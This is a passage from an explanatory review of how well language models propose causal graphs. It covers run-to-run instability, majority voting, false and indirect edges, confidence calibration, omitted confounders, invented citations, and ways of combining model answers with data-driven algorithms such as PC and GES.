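| Pairs | 0.59 ± 0.05 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | −0.60 to 0.52 |
| Breadth-first | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | −0.78 to 0 |
| Three branches | 0.69 ± 0.09 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 to 0.05 |

Pairwise prompting had the smallest spread in F1, but its five graphs gave estimates with opposite signs. The branching method had the best F1 but never found the path. The edge it missed, from sex to brain volume, appeared in only one of its 15 draft graphs.

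The reported spread for breadth-first prompting is too small because the researchers replaced one run with a new one. In the discarded run, the model answered that nothing affected any of the variables, which gave an empty graph. Including it would have made the average F1 roughly 0.52 and the standard deviation about 0.3.

They also tried one, three and five branches, running each setting once. Going from one branch to five raised F1 from 0.56 to 0.67 on Asia and from 0.20 to 0.30 on Child. However, a separate three-branch run on Asia scored 0.75, better than five branches, while three repeats of it averaged 0.66. Because runs of the same setting differ this much, a single run of each can't show how many branches are best.

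### What a majority vote can and can't fix

The obvious response to unstable graphs is to run the prompt several times and keep the edges that appear in most runs. Call the chance that one run is right about an edge p. Five independent runs give the right majority with probability

- 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

where the three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five runs are right.

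| Right in one run | Right after a vote of 5 | Right after a vote of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 84% | 92% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 16% | 8% |

Voting removes random error but strengthens systematic error, because more runs bring the result closer to the model's usual answer, whether or not that answer is true. For example, if a model draws the false edge Smoker → Dyspnoea in 70% of runs, the edge will survive 84% of five-run votes.

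The overall gain from voting depends on the share of pairs the model usually gets right. Suppose a network has 100 pairs of variables, and the model is right 70% of the time on 80 of them and 30% of the time on the other 20. On average, one run will get 62 pairs right and a five-run vote about 70. If the pairs are split 50–50 between the two groups, both methods will average 50.

Majority voting has brought modest gains. In the graph-of-thoughts study, a majority vote of three drafts raised F1 from 0.65 for a single draft to 0.68 on the Alzheimer's network, and from 0.22 to 0.24 on Child. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, a vote over five runs of GPT-5-mini had little effect on how well its ratings matched human ones. These small gains suggest that most of the errors were systematic. Random errors may be more common in small models, which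 would explain why Babakov and colleagues' simulated experts, whose answers are also combined by majority vote, clearly helped only Llama 3.1 8B.

Complete agreement is not proof either. Verma and colleagues tracked how much a model's answers about each edge varied as they gave it more data in batches. For one dataset about website visits, the variation fell to zero by the sixth batch, but the final graph had an F1 of only 0.20. (The reference graph was itself the output of an algorithm, so some of the apparent errors may not be real.)

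Voting across different models did not clearly improve accuracy when Xie and colleagues checked links against biomedical databases, even though different models may not share the same mistakes. The databases confirmed 37.7% of the best single model's checkable links, compared with 35.8% of those found by at least two models, 36.9% of those found by at least three and 42.3% of those found by all four. Even the improvement with all four could be chance. Requiring all four to agree also left just 1,086 of the 95,981 links. This may suit someone who wants a short list of well-known links, but it would discard most of a causal graph.

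### Building a causal order from repeated answers

A majority vote discards the difference between a 5–0 result and a 3–2 one. Baldo, Ferreira and Assaad, in *Retrieving Classes of Causal Orders with Inconsistent Knowledge Bases*, use that difference to decide which answers to overrule when they contradict each other. Their method produces a causal order, not a graph, and has four steps:

1. The model rewrites a question such as "Is stress a cause of drinking?" in several equivalent ways, then answers each version with yes or no. The consistency score is the share of yeses, and an unusable answer counts as half. The reverse question gets its own score.
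2. For each pair of variables, a program keeps the direction with the higher score. If the scores are equal, it leaves the direction open.
3. If the chosen directions form a cycle, the program reverses arrows to remove it, choosing the reversals that keep the total score as high as possible.
4. If several orders tie for the highest total, the program returns all of them.

An earlier version, *Discovery of Maximally Consistent Causal Orders with Large Language Models* (2024), used wordings that differed only in the verb, such as "cause", "provoke" or "affect".

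Take three variables with these scores:

| Pair | Score in this direction | Score in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Stress → drinking | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Drinking → poor sleep | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Poor sleep → stress | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The higher scores form a cycle. Reversing either of the first two arrows would lower the total by 0.5, but reversing the arrow from poor sleep to stress would lower it by only 0.1. The program therefore reverses that arrow and returns the order stress, drinking, poor sleep.

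Baldo and colleagues prove that the method returns the true order if the correct direction has the higher score for every pair. If some pairs are tied, the true order is among those it returns. Systematic errors in the model's answers can break this guarantee, so they are as much of a problem here as in a vote. The method also chooses a direction for a pair with scores of 0.1 and 0, even though the model almost always answered that there was no link. This is harmless because an order doesn't specify which edges exist.

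They tested GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on 11 graphs with three to eight variables. Nine of the graphs came from research papers, mostly in epidemiology. The method placed every cause before its effects on seven graphs, while their implementation of Vashishtha and colleagues' triplet method did so on three. They then used the orders and simulated data to estimate one effect in each graph. The estimates were within 0.05 of the true value on the seven graphs with correct orders, but the estimate was off by 0.62 on a graph about supermarkets and body weight, where the order had the most mistakes.

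These graphs are very small, and the number of answers needed rises quickly with size. With ten wordings per question, 8 variables need 560 answers and 50 variables need 24,500. Finding the best order also becomes much harder as the number of cycles grows. Baldo and colleagues note that the model may have been trained on the papers their graphs came from, although in most cases it did not recognise them when asked.

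## False edges, invented sources and stated confidence

Repeating a prompt can't expose an error that a model makes nearly every time. Finding such errors requires comparing many answers with a reference graph and sorting the wrong ones by type. Kumar and colleagues did this in August 2026 with 12 open-weight models, seven small (4 to 14 billion parameters) and five large (31 to 72 billion). The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, and the newest was Gemma 4, from 2026.

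The researchers asked models about every ordered pair of variables in six graphs from *CausalGraphBench*, so Smoker → Cancer and Cancer → Smoker would be separate questions. Testing all 41,354 pairs on 12 models with five prompt styles took about 2.5 million queries. The models had to answer yes or no and state their confidence from 0 to 100%.

### Far too many arrows

Averaged over the prompt styles, recall exceeded precision in 68 of the 72 combinations of model and graph. The models found a fair proportion of the true edges but added many more false ones. The table shows averages for the five large models. SHD is divided by the number of ordered pairs of variables, so an empty graph's score is the share of pairs that have an edge in the true graph.

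| Graph | Variables | Recall | Precision | SHD per pair | Empty graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (seven-variable version) | 7 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| River status | 15 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.292 | 0.119 |
| COVID-19 vaccine risks | 20 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.104 | 0.068 |
| Coal gasifier | 39 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.225 | 0.026 |
| Hepar II | 70 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.191 | 0.025 |
| MUNIN | 186 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.269 | 0.008 |

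The five large models beat the empty graph only on Asia. Four of them could list Asia's variables from a description of its source, so memory may explain part of that result. The small models had a lower average F1 than the large ones on five of the graphs and the same F1 on MUNIN.

### How a 19% error rate leaves 8% precision

Hepar II, the liver disease network, shows how precision can fall so low. Its 70 variables form 70 × 69 = 4,830 ordered pairs. Kumar and colleagues count 123 edges, the same number listed in bnlearn, so 4,707 pairs have no edge.

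The large models found 59% of the edges on average. Kumar and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate for this graph, meaning the share of non-edges that the models wrongly called edges, but the SHD implies that it was about 19%. So a typical graph would contain:

- correct edges: 0.59 × 123 ≈ 73
- false edges: 0.19 × 4,707 ≈ 894
- precision: 73 / (73 + 894) ≈ 0.075, or nearly 8%

A model with these rates correctly classifies 81% of the non-edges. But Hepar II has 38 non-edges for every edge, so the false edges from the other 19% far outnumber the correct edges.

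The same model's precision would rise to 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.19), or about 76%, on a sample in which half the pairs had an edge. GPT-4's precision of 74% on the neuropathic pain graph in 2023 came from a sample like this. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision on a graph as sparse as Hepar II would have been about 7%.

The next table holds recall on Hepar II at 59% and varies the false-positive rate. The last column adds the 50 edges the model misses.

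| False-positive rate | False edges | Precision | False and missing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 894 | 8% | 944 |
| 10% | 471 | 13% | 521 |
| 5% | 235 | 24% | 285 |
| 1.55% | 73 | 50% | 123 |
| 1% | 47 | 61% | 97 |

An empty graph has 123 errors. A model with this recall would have fewer only if it wrongly accepted fewer than about one in 64 non-edges.

### Indirect and reversed relations

Kumar and colleagues sorted the non-edges into three groups. In the cancer network, they would be:

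- **Reversed:** Cancer → Smoker, because the reference graph has the opposite arrow.
- **Indirect:** Smoker → Dyspnoea, because smoking affects breathing only through cancer.
- **Other:** everything else, such as Pollution → Smoker, or XRay → Dyspnoea, which share a cause.

The table shows how often the models answered "yes" for each group, over all models, graphs and prompts.

| Relation in the reference graph | Queries | "Yes" | False edges with a stated confidence of at least 80% |
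|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 161,520 | 40.0% | 80.8% |
| Reversed | 29,559 | 36.0% | 84.6% |
| Other | 2,256,303 | 28.2% | 78.4% |

The average recall figures imply that the models answered "yes" to about 51% of the true edges. They said "yes" more often to pairs with some causal connection than to pairs with none, but accepted direct edges only slightly more often than indirect ones.

The prompts probably contributed to the indirect errors, because they left out the graph's other variables. Also, the question in all five was whether A causes B, and the three that included the word "directly" used it only in the request for a confidence score. These features of the prompts don't explain the reversed errors.

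Indirect and reversed pairs had the highest error rates, but they accounted for only about 11% of the false edges. The remaining 89% came from the far larger "other" group, so perfectly distinguishing direct from indirect effects would still leave most of the false edges in place. MUNIN supplies 83% of the pairs, so these totals mainly describe one difficult graph. However, indirect pairs had a higher error rate than other non-edges on all six graphs, and reversed pairs did on five.

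Kumar and colleagues caution that some of these "false" edges may be causally plausible, because each reference graph is one published version and may reflect its creators' choices about detail. This could explain many of the indirect errors, but it is less convincing for a Hepar II graph with 967 arrows, almost 14 per variable.

### Changing the prompt

Each of the five prompt styles gave the model more help than the one before. For each style and each kind of non-edge, the table shows the share of queries in which the model gave a false edge with a stated confidence of at least 80%.

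| Prompt style | Indirect | Reversed | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 13.6% | 16.9% | 9.5% |
| Names and descriptions | 21.7% | 21.8% | 12.1% |
| Descriptions and step-by-step reasoning | 35.2% | 30.3% | 21.5% |
| Descriptions and worked examples | 35.8% | 36.6% | 25.0% |
| Descriptions, examples and reasoning | 55.2% | 46.4% | 42.5% |

Prompts that gave more help produced more confident false edges, but sparser prompts missed more true ones. In an extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B found one of MUNIN's 273 edges when given only names. With descriptions, examples and reasoning, it found about 249 but proposed some 25,000 edges in total. No prompt style gave the best balance for every model and graph.

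The worked examples may have biased the models toward answering "yes". Three of the five were answered "yes", although fewer than one pair in five has an edge even in the densest of the six graphs. The two "no" examples paired exercise with income and height with intelligence. Neither showed how to reject an indirect or reversed relation, where an example would have been most useful.

Kumar and colleagues also tried replacing the two yes-or-no questions about each pair of variables with one three-way question. The model had to choose between a direct edge from the first variable to the second, one from the second to the first, and no direct edge, so it could not draw arrows both ways. They tested this on four models and four graphs, giving the models variable names and descriptions. The table compares the averages for the two formats.

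| Model | Recall | F1 | SHD per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.570 → 0.678 | 0.261 → 0.194 | 0.200 → 0.276 |
| Phi-4 | 0.416 → 0.627 | 0.234 → 0.303 | 0.132 → 0.145 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.816 → 0.714 | 0.270 → 0.275 | 0.242 → 0.205 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.076 → 0.795 | 0.098 → 0.236 | 0.068 → 0.294 |

Only Gemma improved on both F1 and SHD, and its gain in F1 was tiny. Llama found ten times as many true edges but added so many false ones that its graphs got much worse. On MUNIN, it drew an edge between 91% of the variable pairs that have none.

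Llama also seems to have relied on the order of the variables. On MUNIN, it found 99% of the edges that ran from the first variable in the question to the second, and none of those that ran the other way. Qwen3 4B found 88% of the first group and none of the second. A model that nearly always picks the first option would produce this pattern without using any knowledge of the subject.

### Calibration and four kinds of confidence

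False edges would be less of a problem if a model's confidence revealed which ones they were. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. Kumar and colleagues used ten bins and squared the gaps:

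- ECE = Σ (answers in the bin / all answers) × (accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin)²

where the sum covers all ten bins. Zero is perfect.

Good calibration isn't enough to identify false edges. Someone who answers "no edge, 97% sure" for every pair in Hepar II will be right 97% of the time, which is excellent calibration but doesn't help anyone find an edge. Researchers therefore also use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

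Kumar and colleagues compared four sources of confidence:

- **Stated confidence** is the percentage that the model writes.
- **Token probability** is the probability that the model assigns to its "yes" or "no", rescaled so that the two add up to 1.
- **Agreement across prompts** is the share of the five prompt styles that gave the majority answer.
- **Agreement across models** is the share of models in the same size group that gave the majority answer to the same prompt.

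The table shows averages over the six graphs.

| Source | ECE, large models | AUROC, large models | AUROC, small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across prompts | 0.016 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Agreement across models | 0.024 | 0.704 | 0.692 |
| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.582 | 0.611 |
| Stated confidence | 0.205 | 0.448 | 0.358 |

Because the gaps are squared, an ECE of 0.205 means confidence and accuracy typically differed by roughly 45 percentage points, and an ECE of 0.016 means they differed by about 13.

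Token probabilities were often close to 100% whether the answer was right or wrong. Kumar and colleagues tried to make these probabilities less extreme by dividing the model's saved scores by a higher temperature. This improved Gemma 4 31B's calibration, but it can't turn a wrong "yes" into a "no", and it left the AUROC almost unchanged.

#### Why stated confidence scored below a coin toss

An AUROC below 0.5 means the models stated more confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The scoring probably explains some of this. Three of the prompts asked for the model's confidence that A directly causes B, so "No, 0%" could sensibly mean certainty that there was no edge, but the researchers scored it as zero confidence in the "no".

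At least one model seems to have done this. Given only variable names, Llama 3.3 70B found none of the coal gasifier's 39 edges, and the ECE for its stated confidence was 0.939. Nearly all of its "no" answers were right, because 97% of the pairs have no edge, so an ECE that high is hard to explain unless the model wrote close to 0% beside almost every "no".

The worked examples may also have affected the models' stated confidence. They gave confidences of 93% to 98% for "yes" and 88% to 90% for "no". Most of the models' errors were false edges, which are wrong "yes" answers, so a model that copied those numbers would be more confident when it was wrong.

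Neither problem affects the finding about overconfident false edges. An answer of "Yes, 90%" means the same thing under either reading. More than 80% of the false edges on indirect and reversed pairs had a stated confidence of at least 80%, so a user who kept only the edges with high stated confidence would keep most of these false ones.

#### How much agreement helps

Agreement had the best average scores, but its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With only six graphs, no advantage could have been significant. Even if one method wins on all six, the smallest p-value the test can produce is 2/2⁶, or about 0.031. There were six comparisons, so the correction multiplies the smallest p-value by six, giving 0.19, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. We therefore can't tell from this test whether the advantage is real.

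For the large models, Kumar and colleagues kept only the edges that at least four of the five prompt styles supported. This removed 44.7% of the edges and raised average precision from 0.250 to 0.331, but about two-thirds of the remaining edges were still false. F1 barely changed (0.314 to 0.310) because the filter also removed some correct edges.

Agreement was also more informative for some graphs and prompts than for others. Among the large models, it had an AUROC of 0.90 on the COVID-19 graph when the prompt asked for reasoning. On MUNIN, with examples and reasoning, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. As with a majority vote, a mistake that most prompts produce will look reliable.

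Batool and colleagues also rely on repeated answers instead of stated confidence. They collect several explanations for each possible edge, group them by meaning and calculate their entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when all the explanations mean the same thing. A separate check keeps an edge only if the model can give a mechanism specific to that pair. Without that check, the general rule that demographic variables can affect clinical measurements would justify an edge for every such pair.

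Another option is to compare the model's answers with those of other methods. *CauTion* estimates a model's accuracy from pairs of variables on which data-driven algorithms agree, treating their shared answer as correct. This can catch mistakes the model makes consistently. But the algorithms can agree on a wrong answer, and the pairs they agree on may be easier than the disputed ones.

### Variables missing from the list

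All of these tests give the model a fixed list of variables. In a new study, somebody has to draw up that list first, and a model can leave out an important variable. Aziz and Brookhart (2025), in *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 propose both the variables and the arrows between them for a hypothetical study of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, prevent cardiovascular disease. The study would compare adults who take statins with adults who don't.

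The researchers gave GPT-4o four prompts: a plain request, one with an example, one with detailed instructions and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They gave o1 only the plain request. They ran each combination of model and prompt three times, which produced 15 graphs.

They checked the graphs against seven factors from a standard score for ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease: age, gender, race, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking. None of the graphs included race. Seven of the 15 included the other six factors. Six left out cholesterol, including all three from o1, and two left out gender. GPT-4o's graphs were most complete when it reasoned step by step, and all three of those graphs lacked only race.

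Leaving out cholesterol is a serious mistake in this study. Doctors prescribe statins to people with high cholesterol, who already have a higher risk of heart disease, so ignoring it could make statins look less effective than they are. Aziz and Brookhart argue that leaving out race would probably bias the results as well, because racial disparities in cardiovascular disease are well documented. The risk score is an imperfect checklist for confounders, though, because it lists things that predict disease, and a confounder must also affect who takes the drug.

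One graph had arrows in both directions between statin use and cholesterol, which makes a cycle. Both effects are real, since high cholesterol leads doctors to prescribe statins, and statins then lower cholesterol. A correct graph would have separate variables for cholesterol before and after treatment.

The table separates three kinds of error, using this study as an example.

| Error | Example | Effect on the analysis |
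|---|---|---|
| False edge | An arrow from cholesterol after treatment to the earlier decision to take statins | The analyst may adjust for cholesterol after treatment and hide part of the drug's benefit |
| Omitted variable | No variable for cholesterol before treatment | The analyst compares groups that had different risks from the start |
| Invented source | A nonexistent paper cited for the arrow from smoking to heart disease | The arrow is still right, but the citation gives no evidence for it |

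Precision and recall measure only errors in the edges between the given variables, so a graph could score perfectly and still omit the most important confounder.

Some false edges do no harm. An extra arrow between two pre-treatment variables may change nothing, or may lead the analyst to adjust for something unnecessary. A missing arrow can be worse, because leaving it out means assuming that one variable has no direct effect on another. This is a reason to tolerate some extra edges in a first draft, but not hundreds.

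### Sources that don't exist

Only seven of the 15 runs in the statin study cited any sources. When the prompt included an example, GPT-4o cited 10 papers in its first run, all of which existed. It cited 10 in its second run and 11 in its third, of which four and two, respectively, did not exist. o1 cited nine papers in its first run, all of which existed, and six in its second, one of which did not. Its third run also included an invented paper. Several of the real papers had a wrong author, year, title or link. Aziz and Brookhart checked titles and abstracts for relevance, but this doesn't establish that the papers supported the arrows.

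Newer models still invent sources when they can't search the web. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three models for 100 references each on the intensive care of brain conditions. They turned off web search and told the models not to make anything up. Even so, 8% of the references from DeepSeek-V3, 27% from GPT-5.3 and 50% from Grok-4 did not exist. In total, 69% of GPT-5.3's references either did not exist or had a smaller mistake, such as a wrong year.

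Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, ran a larger test, also without web search. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it. Across all models, 55% of the responses were invented references, compared with 35% for the five models released in 2026. The test may be harder than ordinary use, because in 50 of the passages the original reference was itself invented, so there may have been no obvious paper to name.

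Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention, at 10%, but it declined to answer 52% of the time. When it answered, 21% of its references were invented. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of fully correct references (55%), followed by GPT-5.5 (48%). Models often named a real paper and its first author correctly but made up the other authors.

Searching the web reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed.

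Rao and colleagues then gave GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for checking links. The share of links the tool confirmed as broken fell from 5–16% to under 1%. The smaller GPT-5 nano did less well because it kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged. A working link shows only that the page exists, so someone still has to read the page to check whether it supports the arrow.

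## Comparison and combination with data-driven algorithms

An analyst who has measurements as well as variable names can run an algorithm such as PC or GES, with or without a language model's help. In August 2026, Kitson and Constantinou compared measurements with variable names as sources of evidence on 26 published graphs. They simulated datasets of 10,000 rows from each graph and merged the output of versions of PC and GES and a third algorithm that, like GES, searches for the best-scoring graph. For the variable names, they used the graphs described earlier, which pooled answers from three inexpensive models.

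Using the data gave a higher F1 than using the names on 19 of the 26 graphs. Average F1 was 0.66 from data and 0.57 from names, and average SHD was 24.7 from data and 43.4 from names. Relative to data, names did best on a graph about football matches (F1 of 0.82 against 0.40) and worst on one about pneumonia in children (0.25 against 0.64).

*CauTion*, from June 2026, includes a similar comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built graphs using breadth-first prompting without data, while PC and GES each had 5,000 rows of data. The table shows SHD.

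| Network | Variables | PC | GES | Claude Sonnet 4.6, no data | Empty graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Insurance | 27 | 25 | 22 | 25 | 52 |
| Water | 32 | 55 | 47 | 54 | 66 |
| Alarm | 37 | 14 | 8 | 44 | 46 |
| Barley | 48 | 56 | 54 | 121 | 84 |
| Win95pts | 76 | 72 | 40 | 147 | 112 |

Claude did about as well as PC on Insurance and Water but much worse on the three largest graphs, and on two of those it did worse than an empty graph. Results also varied widely between models, and on Barley the same prompting method gave an SHD of 100 with Qwen3-8B and 459 with DeepSeek-V3.2.

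Both studies probably overestimate how well the algorithms perform, because the researchers simulated the data from the reference graphs. The data therefore had no unmeasured common causes, missing values or measurement errors. Kitson and Constantinou accept that algorithms would probably do worse on real data.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* tests language models on randomly generated graphs, which they could not have memorised. The variables were given names from CauseNet, the collection of causal claims from the web, so that every edge matched a claim. Each dataset had 5,000 simulated rows. With five variables, Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well without data as a version of PC did with it. With 15 variables, its F1 was 0.36, against 0.62 for PC. This test may also favour data-driven algorithms, because CauseNet doesn't list every causal relationship. A language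 model loses points for proposing a true link that is missing from CauseNet, while the simulated data contain no evidence of that link.

### When names do better

Variable names work better than data when there are few rows. Lyu and colleagues varied the number of rows for two networks and, in a separate experiment, asked GPT-4o-mini for the whole graph. Together, the results show roughly how many rows are needed before data work better than names. The table gives F1 scores.

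| Evidence | Insurance | Hepar II |
|---|---|---|
| PC with extra orientation rules, 100 rows | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 500 rows | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 rows | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 rows | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 rows | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole-graph prompt | 0.35 | 0.12 |

On Insurance, the algorithm needed between 1,000 and 2,000 rows to beat GPT-4o-mini. On Hepar II, it needed only a few hundred, because the model's graph was so poor. The algorithm would presumably need more rows to beat a stronger model.

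Susanti and Färber (2025), in *Can LLMs Leverage Observational Data*, gave PC and GES between 100 and 1,000 rows of data and compared them with a January 2024 version of GPT-4. With breadth-first prompting and no data, GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.85 on Asia, compared with 0.50 for PC and 0.38 for GES. On Cancer, GPT-4 scored 0.66 and both algorithms scored 0.33. On Survey, a small network about how people travel, GPT-4 and PC tied at 0.50. Adding 100 rows of data to the prompt raised GPT-4's scores by 0.04 to 0.11. All three graphs are old and public, so GPT-4 may have reproduced parts of them from its training data.

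Lyu and colleagues' newer graphs avoid that problem because they appeared after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended. On two medical graphs with 11 variables, about COVID-19 in the lungs and Alzheimer's disease, the whole-graph prompt scored 0.55 both times, while the best of three algorithms related to PC scored 0.32 and 0.53. The algorithms scored higher on larger graphs, with 0.28 against the prompt's 0.17 on COVID-19 complications (63 variables) and 0.25 against 0.22 on river flow (211 variables). A language model seems most useful for a short list of variables in a familiar field.

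If the variable names carry no meaning, a language model has little information from which to infer the causal graph. An algorithm such as PC never uses the names, so replacing them with aliases doesn't affect it.

### Different mistakes

Kitson and Constantinou found that names and data tend to produce different errors:

| | Data | Names |
|---|---|---|
| True edges found, ignoring direction | 80% | 60% |
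| Found edges with the right direction | 77% | 96% |
| False edges that are reversed true edges | 60% | 7% |

Another 31% of the models' false edges joined a variable to one of its indirect effects, and 30% joined two variables that share a common cause. An algorithm can often rule out both kinds by testing for conditional independence. Conversely, many of the algorithms' errors are reversed arrows, which somebody who understood the variables could correct.

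Across the 26 graphs, the algorithms also found 445 true edges that the models missed, compared with 103 that only the models found.

### Data-driven graphs change too

The PC algorithm gives the same graph every time it runs on the same data with the same settings. This makes it more repeatable than a language model, but a slightly different sample can produce a different graph.

*Shaky Structures* measured this with four algorithms on 23 software datasets, covering program defects, software configuration, and simulated project management. In one experiment, the researchers repeatedly removed a random 10% of the rows and learned a new graph from the rest. They compared the graphs using the Jaccard index, which is 1 for identical graphs. One of the algorithms, FCI, is a variant of PC that allows for unmeasured common causes.

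| Data | PC | FCI | GES | LiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Configuration | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Project management | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Two graphs with 50 edges each share about 46 edges if their Jaccard index is 0.84, and about 22 if it is 0.29. So removing a tenth of the data could change most of a graph, but it often didn't, and the researchers describe this kind of instability as "not always present". Having more rows did not ensure stability. The project management datasets gave the least stable graphs even though they had 10,000 rows each, while most of the defect datasets had a few hundred.

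Settings made a larger difference. PC needs a significance level, a cutoff for deciding whether two variables are independent. The researchers tried 999 levels from 0.001 to 0.999 and compared each graph with the first. The average Jaccard index was 0.51 on the defect data and 0.12 on the project management data. Few analysts would use a level near 0.999, so these averages overstate how much the graphs would vary in practice. But several defect graphs also changed sharply between 0.025 and 0.075, a range that includes the common choice of 0.05.

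Such changes can reverse a conclusion. In data from version 1.5 of Ant, a programming tool, PC's graph showed bugs affecting the number of lines of code. In data from version 1.7, its graph showed the number of lines affecting bugs, which makes more sense.

Merging several graphs helps, as it does with repeated answers from a model. Kitson and Constantinou's algorithms averaged an F1 of 0.60 in individual runs and 0.66 after merging across algorithms and samples.

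The algorithms also have theoretical guarantees. With unlimited data, PC and GES find the right equivalence class if their assumptions hold, and an analyst can consider whether each assumption is plausible. There is no comparable theorem establishing when a language model's graph is right.

### Hard constraints

The simplest way to combine the two sources is to turn the model's answers into hard constraints, which the algorithm must obey. A constraint can require an arrow, require an edge in either direction, or forbid an edge.

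PC can use these constraints to reduce computation. If a constraint requires an edge between two variables, PC doesn't need to test whether they are independent. If Smoker must affect Cancer, PC can also exclude Cancer from the possible direct causes of Smoker.

Forbidding an edge is trickier, as Schubert, Aslanidis and colleagues (2026) show in *Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery*. Suppose the true graph is the chain Smoker → Cancer → XRay, and PC is given the correct constraint that no edge joins Smoker and XRay. PC still needs to test whether the two are independent, because it also uses the result to choose directions. The test would show that they become independent only once Cancer is known, so Cancer can't be a collider. Two popular software packages skip the test and assume that Smoker and XRay were independent from the start. They then draw Smoker → Cancer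 ← XRay, which reverses the arrow between Cancer and XRay even though the constraint was correct.

Schubert and colleagues fix this by postponing the test instead of skipping it. They prove that their version of PC recovers everything the data and the constraints imply, provided the tests make no errors and the constraints never contradict the true graph. Constraints that come from language models often do contradict it.

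### Soft priors

A soft prior makes some graphs more likely than others without ruling any out. Algorithms such as GES already score each graph, so the prior can simply be added to the score:

- score(G) = log P(D | G) − (k / 2) × log N + log P(G)

The first two terms are the Bayesian information criterion. P(D | G) is the probability of the data under graph G with its best-fitting parameters, k is the number of parameters and N is the number of rows. The last term is the prior, where P(G) is the probability of the graph according to the model.

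Pollution, Smoker and Cancer, three variables from the cancer network, show how this differs from a hard constraint. Pollution and Smoker both affect Cancer. Suppose a language model reverses one arrow and answers that Cancer affects Smoker, perhaps because many patients quit smoking after their diagnosis. Suppose also that we have 10,000 rows of data that match the textbook's probabilities exactly. The table compares three graphs, with all scores relative to the true graph.

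| Graph | Fit to the data | Complexity penalty | Total from data | Total with soft prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution → Cancer ← Smoker (true) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pollution → Cancer → Smoker | −11.1 | +4.6 | −6.5 | −5.1 |
| The same, plus Pollution → Smoker | 0 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −3.2 |

Using the model's answer as a hard constraint rules out the true graph, so the algorithm has to choose between the second and third graphs. The second can't explain why pollution and smoking are related among cancer patients, so the algorithm picks the third, which adds a wrong edge to the model's original mistake.

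The same answer does no harm when used as a soft prior. If the model assigns 80% probability to an arrow from Cancer to Smoker and 20% to the reverse, each graph with the wrong arrow gains log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4 points, relative to the true graph. The true graph still has the highest score, by 3.2 points.

The data can't always override a prior, though. A 99% prior from the model would add 4.6 points, enough for a tie, so an overconfident model could still outweigh 10,000 rows. With only 1,000 rows, the second graph would beat the true one by 2.3 points even without a prior, because the sample has too few cancer patients to justify the extra parameter. If Pollution were not on the list, both directions between Smoker and Cancer would fit equally well, and even a 51% prior would determine the arrow's direction.

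### Orienting only the open edges

A more cautious approach is to run the algorithm first and ask the model only about edges that the data leave undirected. The model then can't add an edge or reverse a direction the algorithm has found.

One wrong answer can still cause several errors. Without Pollution, the other four variables of the cancer network are joined by three undirected lines that meet at Cancer. If the model correctly answers that Smoker affects Cancer, the other two arrows must point away from Cancer, since the tests have ruled out a collider there, and the graph is complete. But if the first question is about XRay and the model wrongly answers that XRay affects Cancer, the same rule makes Cancer affect Smoker, so two of the three arrows are wrong.

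*CauTion*'s comparison includes a method of this kind, LLM-MEC, which starts from PC's graph. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, its SHD was slightly better than PC's on three networks, worse on one and the same on two. Its results hardly depended on the language model, but it improved very little on PC and did not correct any edges that PC had missed or reversed.

### MosaCD

Lyu and colleagues' MosaCD also starts with lines from PC, but asks the model about all of them before PC has chosen any directions:

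1. PC finds the undirected lines and records which variables separated each unconnected pair.
2. The model gives a direction for each line, based on the names, descriptions and test results. It answers five times with the options in one order and five times in the other. MosaCD keeps a direction only if it wins the majority in both orders.
3. MosaCD drops any direction that contradicts the tests or creates a cycle.
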